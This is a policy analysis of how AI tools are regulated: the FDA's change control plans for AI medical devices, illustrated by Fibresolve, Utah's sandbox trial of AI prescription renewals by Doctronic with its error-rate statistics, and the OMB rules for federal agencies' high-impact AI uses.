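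Fibresolve's label states that doctors cannot use it to rule out IPF, so a version sold for that purpose would almost certainly have fallen outside the plan and needed a new application. The FDA's guidance describes a similar case, a hypothetical intensive-care alarm that sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets these terms, and the maker updates the label, tells users and releases it. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The new ability might save lives, but the maker has to apply again because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

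### Errors carried over from the first review

The arrangement depends heavily on the original review, because the plan reuses its tests. Fibresolve's original review left a good deal of doubt. *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA's public summary of its decision, says that reviewers disagreed with the study's main endpoints. For sensitivity, Imvaria compared the device with five specialists, who found just 13% of the IPF patients because Imvaria had told them to flag only definite cases. For specificity, the device only had to beat a fixed mark of 80%, although the same specialists scored 96%. The FDA called this statistically unsound because it favoured the device in both comparisons.

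The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, and both scanners and diagnostic guidelines have changed since. The FDA authorised the device anyway, judging that it offered a "small probable benefit" as one piece of evidence for a team of specialists, who could catch its false alarms. A false alarm can be serious, because a patient wrongly treated for IPF may miss a treatment that would cure the disease they actually have.

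Version 2 was then tested against the same 80% threshold on the same 300 patients. Reusing a test set makes it easy to compare versions directly and detect small differences. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trained version 2 on other patients, but they acknowledge that the test was not a new independent validation. Any flaw in the first test carries over to every later test on the same patients. If the 300 patients don't resemble those in today's clinics, version 2 could pass every test in its plan and still perform worse than expected in practice.

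Outsiders would have trouble spotting this. The FDA now recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the results a change must achieve. The Fibresolve summary, which covers a decision made before the final guidance, does not mention the plan. People learned how the change worked because the researchers chose to publish a paper. Commenters on the draft guidance had asked for more detail on what labels and public summaries should contain, according to the transcript of an FDA webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025).

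This also limits what anyone can conclude from the growing number of authorised devices. The total of 1,247 includes products with and without plans, and it doesn't rise when a maker changes a product under a plan. To judge whether plans work, someone would need to know how many changes makers attempted, how many failed their tests, and how often a released version led to a recall. Most of that information is in the makers' quality records, which the FDA can inspect but the public can't. Fibresolve is therefore a useful illustration of the method but weak evidence that plans are safe in general, especially since companies are more likely to publish updates that went well.

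### When the model degrades

The main objection to these plans is that a reviewer who approves one today can't foresee how the model will fail in three years. Supporters reply that fixed limits and monitoring will keep the harm small. How convincing this reply is depends on why the device gets worse.

Sometimes the update itself causes the problem, because retraining may improve the average result while harming a small group of patients, or may fit the model too closely to the new data. Fixed limits deal with this fairly well because the maker must test each version before release against criteria it can't change, and a version that fails never reaches patients. They protect small groups less well. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions of Fibresolve found only 11.8% of IPF cases, and the study was too small to support claims about any subgroup.

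A device can also get worse while its software stays the same, because hospitals buy new scanners, doctors refer different patients, and guidelines redefine the disease. Researchers call this drift, and it affects devices with and without a plan equally. A plan helps because the maker can retrain the model without waiting for another review. The FDA's guidance gives drift as an example of a possible trigger for retraining. But detecting drift requires checking the device against recent patients, because the stored scans in a fixed test never change.

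The law does not make every maker do this. Under Section 515C, the FDA "may require" a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended. In its guidance, the FDA "anticipates" that makers will monitor safety and performance as they make changes. It asks whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. It also asks whether they will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. A maker could answer no to both questions and still argue that the FDA should approve its plan.

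Makers do have to follow general rules on handling complaints and reporting serious incidents. These rules are poorly suited to a diagnostic program, whose mistakes often look like ordinary medical uncertainty. The FDA recognises this gap and asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. Makers may also have to wait months to learn whether the software was right about a typical patient. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from a patient's first assessment to the final diagnosis was 213 days.

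For some devices the FDA goes further. It required Imvaria to run a study after launch, using modern scans, and to update the label with the results. This requirement is the right response to the doubts in the first review, and the study would be a much better test of version 2 than the original 300 patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention continuous monitoring for drift as part of the approach, but the results in their 2026 paper all come from the old scans. Two and a half years after authorisation, the published evidence for the new version still included no monitoring data.

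### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since encouraged wider use of plans and said more about monitoring, mostly in nonbinding documents. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI devices over their whole life. The draft encourages makers to use plans, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), and discusses monitoring after launch to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In August 2025 the FDA replaced its guidance on plans with a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same basic test. If the plan lists a change and the maker carries it out exactly as the protocol requires, the maker documents it in its quality records and doesn't need to submit an application. Most other significant changes require one, as another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), explains. The European Union's AI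 Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan made of a few specific, testable changes, because the device's maker may not have enough control over it. Imvaria decided what to change in Fibresolve and when, but the maker of a medical chatbot often builds on a large model from another company and may know little about how that company trained it. The chatbot can change when the supplier updates the model or when the maker edits the instructions it gives the model. Users can type anything, so no list of test cases covers everything the chatbot will have to handle.

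In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper that proposes no rules. It suggests sorting generative devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. They range from software that only provides information to software that acts alone, for instance by prescribing medicine (Utah has tried AI prescription renewals). The FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify, instead of testing every possible input. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, with evidence ranging from old patient records to a randomised trial, depending on the case.

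The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this monitoring might have to include the supplier's underlying model as well as the device maker's own product.

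Industry broadly supports this direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports sorting devices by independence and consequence, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also wants the FDA not to regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. This matters for clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians), because US law already exempts some of it where the clinician can check the basis for the advice. Exempt software needs no authorisation and therefore no change plan.

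This shift towards later oversight would be better suited to devices that give low-stakes information than to software that acts alone. In either case, the FDA would be relying on later oversight, which is the part of the present system it enforces least consistently. If it lets devices onto the market with less evidence, it should make monitoring a condition of sale, with a date by which the maker must publish results and a performance level below which the maker must withdraw the update.

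## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, seven months before the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, Utah launched a trial of AI software that renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

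Normally a licensed clinician must authorise a renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, argues that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, spot a side effect or new drug interaction, and check that the medicine still works. But patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that not taking medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since many people stop taking a drug for other reasons, such as its side effects.

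### The power to set rules aside

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which regulators relax some rules for a limited time and under conditions. Utah's legislature created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, lets the office sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company only if the head of the agency that regulates the activity also signs. The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks.

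An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. All rules the agreement does not name stay in force. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

### What Doctronic agreed to

Doctronic runs an AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It signed its agreement with the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025, and the state announced the trial on 6 January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

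A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, any side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

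The agreement relaxes three sets of rules. First, the licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. Second, it will treat the software as meeting parts of the telehealth law and exempt it from that law's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Third, it will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient, though patients can still sue. This third promise is hard to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the named doctor as the accountable practitioner behind every order.

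The agreement lists 192 medicines, from vitamin E and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. Controlled substances are excluded. According to the office's memorandum, so are injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The laboratory exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin and statins even though the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

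The signed text has no insurance clause. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. The office now requires participants to carry such cover or insure themselves. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, four months after the launch, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the disclaimer and drop the cap for renewals.

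Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. If it breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement ends. But no set number of errors stops the trial automatically, so officials decide whether to stop it.

### What 250 clean renewals would show

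Supervision loosens in three phases under the signed agreement. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

The original agreement set one total for all 192 drugs in the first phase, but many news reports, including Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Fortune (2026), said that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The office later changed the terms, and each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, so the reported figure is now correct.

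The change matters because 250 cases are weak evidence that serious errors are rare. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of renewals, independently each time. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* renewals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. For 250 renewals without a serious error, the bound is 1.2%, so the true rate could still be as high as one in 83.

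| Renewals with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A run of 250 cases would expose a system that is often wrong, but it would probably miss an error that harms one patient in 1,000. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without such an error. The samples in the third phase help little. If the system handled 20,000 renewals a year and made 20 serious errors, doctors reviewing 5–10% of cases would expect to see one or two of them, after the patients had already received the drug.

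Even these bounds are optimistic, because the renewals are not independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason.

Grouping the drugs raises a similar problem. One of the list's nine classes includes both aspirin and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the office's groups follow these classes and 200 of the 250 renewals were for aspirin, the upper bound on the error rate for the other drugs would be 6% even if no errors were found.

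The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify what rate is good enough to move on. Under the office's current guidance, a tool must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate first, and Doctronic needs the office's approval to leave phase one. The FDA's change plans, by contrast, require the maker to commit to a number before it sees the results.

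### The first nine months

One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients might use the system in its first year. From January to September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data behind those figures and the radio station KUER published it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

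In May, the state published results for the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The table converts the percentages reported by TechTarget (*Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*) and Fierce Healthcare into cases per 1,000.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
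| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Sent the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Sent the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

By the doctors' judgment, the AI made about four times as many possible wrongful blocks (87) as possible wrongful passes (22). The office welcomed this caution in a new system. Wrongful blocks also do little harm, because the patient still gets to see a doctor.

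Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the 97% figure also includes cases where a second doctor overruled the first doctor's objection. Nobody reported asking for a second opinion on the renewals that the first doctor approved, though a second doctor would presumably have objected to some of those too. Seeking a second opinion only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it.

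The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, they might have missed it too. The office has since started an independent review. It also told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but it measures performance on ordinary judgment calls better than it measures the risk of rare disasters.

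The safety record is clean but short. About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic has since said publicly that there were no adverse events. By the 3/*n* rule, fewer than 600 renewals without serious harm can't put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm below 0.5%. The trial was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so most or all of the record comes from the AI and a doctor working together and can't show how patients would fare without the doctor.

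Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops protected controlled substances. It had only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. That order is sensible for safety, but officials may have to decide whether to loosen supervision before they know what patients gain.

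### What the critics changed

The medical board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that other medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

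The state had a good answer to the concern about immediate danger, because a doctor reviewed the AI's renewals before they reached the pharmacy, but its answer on consultation was weaker. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the medical board, so leaving the board out until after the launch was an avoidable mistake.

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it and other critics won several other concessions. The office removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the board. In its May memorandum, it also proposed extra screening questions, regular doctor visits and up-to-date laboratory results for patients on blood thinners.

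The hardest question was whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not why they were prescribed or the patient's recent blood test results. The office considered requiring either the full record or a free video visit with a doctor, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and note the reason whenever a patient declined. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people with no regular doctor, whom the trial is most meant to help, and that ordinary renewals are often based on limited information too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization.

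The comparison with ordinary care is reasonable, but the office conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness and that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. The independent reviewers could provide some by judging a sample of ordinary Utah renewals alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which. Until someone does that, nobody can tell whether the AI's 3% is better or worse than normal practice.

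### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has added trials faster than it has gathered results. It allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines, and on 5 October it announced three more trials. August AI will handle prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy. Nolla Health's app will diagnose acne and prescribe for it, with no doctor writing the prescription.

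Nolla's trial has a shorter first phase than Doctronic's, although deciding on a treatment is harder than continuing one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. If the doctor finds no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That would be reckless for blood thinners, but it is tolerable here because the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

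The state also fixed some of its earlier mistakes. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will also assess new proposals. Officials say the need is pressing. At the October launch, an Intermountain Health executive predicted that up to 40% of today's providers would retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

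In November the office published a draft law for the 2027 session. AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output could operate only under a sandbox agreement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Checking a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. The second and third phases of Doctronic's trial have no meaningful review by that definition. The draft would also bar any agreement from waiving malpractice liability, and would let patients sue whoever controls an AI that acts before review as they would sue a doctor.

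### What financial sandboxes have shown

The best-known sandbox is the one the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016 for new financial products. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, compared firms that had entered it with firms that entered later or never did. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. They attribute this partly to investors learning more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs.

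This is decent evidence that a sandbox removes a roadblock for small companies, but not that customers are safe, because the study measured investment and not losses to consumers. The authority reported in its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group went on towards a wider launch. Perhaps it chose good firms, or perhaps the tests were easy to pass, and the figure doesn't show which.

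Other governments want to apply the method to AI more broadly, and the EU's AI Act provides for national sandboxes. In October 2025, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax individual rules for AI products in fields such as healthcare, and asked for views on a faster way to make successful changes permanent. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in the US Senate. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, compared with a limit of three years in Utah.

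### Who picks the question

Critics object that companies choose which rules to test, and that relaxed rules then become permanent because people are used to them. The first objection is largely true of Utah, where Doctronic approached the state, drafted the safety plan and employed the reviewers. A company will naturally propose a trial that opens a market, which may not be the trial from which the public would learn most. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, warns of "scope creep", in which one accepted use of AI quickly leads to much larger ones. Doctronic's founders were already discussing new prescriptions for antibiotics in January, and by October Utah had let another company's AI write new prescriptions of a different kind.

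The second half has less support so far. Doctronic's trial stayed in its first phase for longer than the company probably hoped, and its terms became stricter. The draft law would keep autonomous systems inside the sandbox instead of legalising them. Hodan Omaar's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* presents the scheme as a model for other states, and Utah has given outsiders more to check than most regulators do by publishing its contracts and disagreement rates.

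By the time the extensions run out, thousands of patients may depend on the service. Utah will be under pressure to keep it, because ending it will look like taking something away, whether or not anyone has shown that it is safe without a doctor. Utah could prepare by deciding now what error rate, number of independently reviewed cases and measured benefit would justify a permanent change, and by requiring that the old rule return if the trial falls short.

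## Rules for AI in US civilian agencies

Doctronic had to persuade Utah officials to set a rule aside, whereas a US federal agency that wants to use AI mostly reviews itself, under instructions from the White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the Biden administration, those instructions were in memo M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

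In both 2024 and 2025, OMB told agencies to use more AI and to put safeguards on uses that could hurt people. In 2024, it asked them to remove barriers involving computing infrastructure, access to data, security authorisation and the handling of generative AI. In 2025, it also told them to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk of a system. The safeguards changed less under the new president than OMB's change in tone suggests.

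| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| When a use on OMB's list of sensitive purposes counts | The AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | The AI is "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Required practices | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting uses | Seven |
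| Who can decide that a listed use does not count | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Main exemptions | Trying out products before buying, and testing to meet the rules | Small, short pilots that the chief AI officer certifies |
| Extensions | One, of up to a year, from OMB | None |
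| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the required practices.

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, access to services such as housing or credit, or health and safety. The definition also covers significant effects on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, policing, immigration, benefits and federal hiring. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

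The 2024 definitions also used the words "principal basis", but a use on the list counted if the AI would significantly influence the outcome. The newer test is harder to apply. If software ranks 1,000 job applicants and an official reads only the top 50, the official makes every final choice, but the ranking has already eliminated 950 people. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

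OMB also dropped the requirements that agencies test rights-impacting AI for gaps in performance between demographic groups, offer people a human alternative, and tell them when AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies must still offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but people are less likely to challenge an AI system's mistake if nobody tells them the agency used AI.

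### One health tool, step by step

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, uses AI to help review colonoscopy results. The tool is one of VA's 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

OMB's procedure starts with whether an AI use is labeled high-impact. OMB presumes that patient diagnosis and treatment are high-impact purposes, and VA applied the label to this tool. An agency may first run a pilot without meeting all seven practices if the chief AI officer certifies the pilot and patients can opt in or out where possible. The pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but OMB sets no maximum number of patients or months, whereas Utah did count patients.

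Two of the seven practices come before full deployment. VA must test the tool in a way that reflects real use and plan how to reduce its risks. If the vendor will not share the model, VA can run test cases through the tool and check the answers. VA must also complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its costs, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at VA who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official may go ahead despite them.

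The other five practices apply while the tool is in use:

- **Monitoring.** Staff check for falling performance and unexpected harm, including harm that arises because the hospital or its patients have changed.
- **Training.** The people who use the output learn how to interpret it and what can go wrong.
- **Human oversight.** Someone is accountable for the tool and can intervene, and where practicable it has a fail-safe.
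- **Appeals.** People whom a decision harms can get a timely human review.
- **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment, and the agency takes their comments into account.

Some of these rules suit a colonoscopy tool better than others. Monitoring matters a great deal, but an appeal is more useful to someone who has lost a benefit than to a patient whose cancer was missed, because the patient does not yet know there is anything to appeal.

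Finally, VA reports the colonoscopy tool in its public inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine questions on risk management for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, one is a checklist, and one requires a written answer. VA answered all nine for all 90 such uses. A veteran can therefore find out whether VA tested the tool, but the form has no field for the tool's error rate.

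### Waivers, and an easier way out

An agency that cannot meet one of the practices must safely stop using the AI or obtain a waiver. In a civilian agency, the chief AI officer decides on waivers in coordination with other officials and cannot delegate the decision, whereas the Pentagon has a board for waiving its own AI requirements. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system in its setting and find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply if a hospital had to switch off a working alarm to test it.

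The chief AI officer keeps a central record of waivers, reassesses them when circumstances change, and must recertify each one every year. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, but it does not need OMB's approval. The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver. Even if the AI use is confidential, the agency must publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. An agency with no waivers must say so, as VA's inspector general does in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*.

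This is a good design on paper, because a named senior official has to give reasons that outsiders can read, and someone has to defend the waiver every year. But agencies have hardly used it. Most inventories that FedScoop checked in April 2026 did not mention waivers. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had also labelled that tool "not high-impact", so it should not have needed a waiver.

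Deciding that a use is not high-impact in the first place is much easier. A lower official can do that with a written notice to the chief AI officer, and all seven practices then no longer apply. In the 2025 inventories, agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not", often on the grounds that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

Some of these decisions are probably right. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and office software is not usually used to decide anyone's rights. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) shows that offices apply the test inconsistently. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one called it high-impact.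 The tool has played a part in decisions about early release.

AI used in federal hiring may also lose its high-impact label. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In 2024, OMB required the same kind of risk assessment for removing a label as for granting a waiver. Restoring that rule would add little work and would remove the incentive to relabel a system instead of seeking a waiver.

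### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, up 69% from 2024. Part of the rise comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Agencies labelled 445 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) labelled rights- or safety-impacting the year before. VA accounted for 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026).

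The share may be lower because most of the new uses are harmless, so it does not by itself show that agencies were avoiding the rules. Brookings found better evidence by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement, and upgraded eight others.

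M-25-21 does not provide for extensions, so an agency that was not ready by 3 April 2026 could stop using the AI, waive a requirement, change its label or miss the deadline. Agencies did all four. VA moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them. NASA and the Labor Department said they had removed or paused uses that did not meet the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

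The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates or replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year and had worked on similar rules since 2024.

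Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk. That figure may not reflect everything that VA and others added around the deadline. It also measures documentation, so some agencies may have tested a system without recording it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 (GAO). The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after Congress made inventories mandatory (FedScoop, *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*). GAO also found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts identified (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

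### The chat tools that VA did not label

The most serious finding was that VA staff were using two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, in clinical care and documentation, but VA had not identified them as high-impact. Staff can use both chatbots for work that involves patient information. The department's inspector general warned of a potential risk to patients in January 2026, in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

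The inspector general partly blamed the campaign against bureaucracy, writing that "VA leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions" (quoted in FedScoop). According to CDO Magazine, leaders put fast access first and considered some safeguards impractical, and officials sometimes treated the chatbots like search engines. VA had supervised its pilot of an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, more closely than the chatbots.

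The scribe's medical purpose was obvious, so somebody was likely to ask whether it was safe. OMB's review covers one use at a time, but a chatbot can be used for many things. OMB lets agencies report common office uses, such as summarising a long report, as a group. Summarising a patient's record for a doctor looks similar on screen, but leaving out an allergy could injure the patient. Agencies must still report high-impact uses individually, so they need to know what their staff use the chatbot for.

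The inspector general recommended that VA evaluate the chatbots as high-impact, oversee their use, and include AI risks in its patient-safety programmes. VA agreed with two of the recommendations and accepted the third, the oversight review, "in principle", according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). After the January warning, VA also worked on letting staff report AI-related incidents through an existing patient-safety system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*. That step may matter more than the high-impact label, because it would give VA a way to learn about errors that nobody predicted.

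### Barriers that are older than the AI rules

About seven in eight reported uses are not high-impact and so do not need the seven practices. If those projects are slow, the cause is mostly elsewhere. Brookings interviewed 11 current and former federal employees and examined job listings, inventories and public comments. The bottlenecks it describes are mainly older rules and shortages:

- **Security.** A system needs an authorisation to operate, which rests on an assessment at one point in time, and major changes usually trigger another. Cloud services go through a separate process, FedRAMP, with a large authorisation package at the start. Both suit software that seldom changes.
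- **Money.** Agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, which is a long time in AI.
- **Hiring.** Of more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016, just under 3% mentioned AI skills.
- **Public feedback.** Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency may need six to nine months to get approval for a survey.

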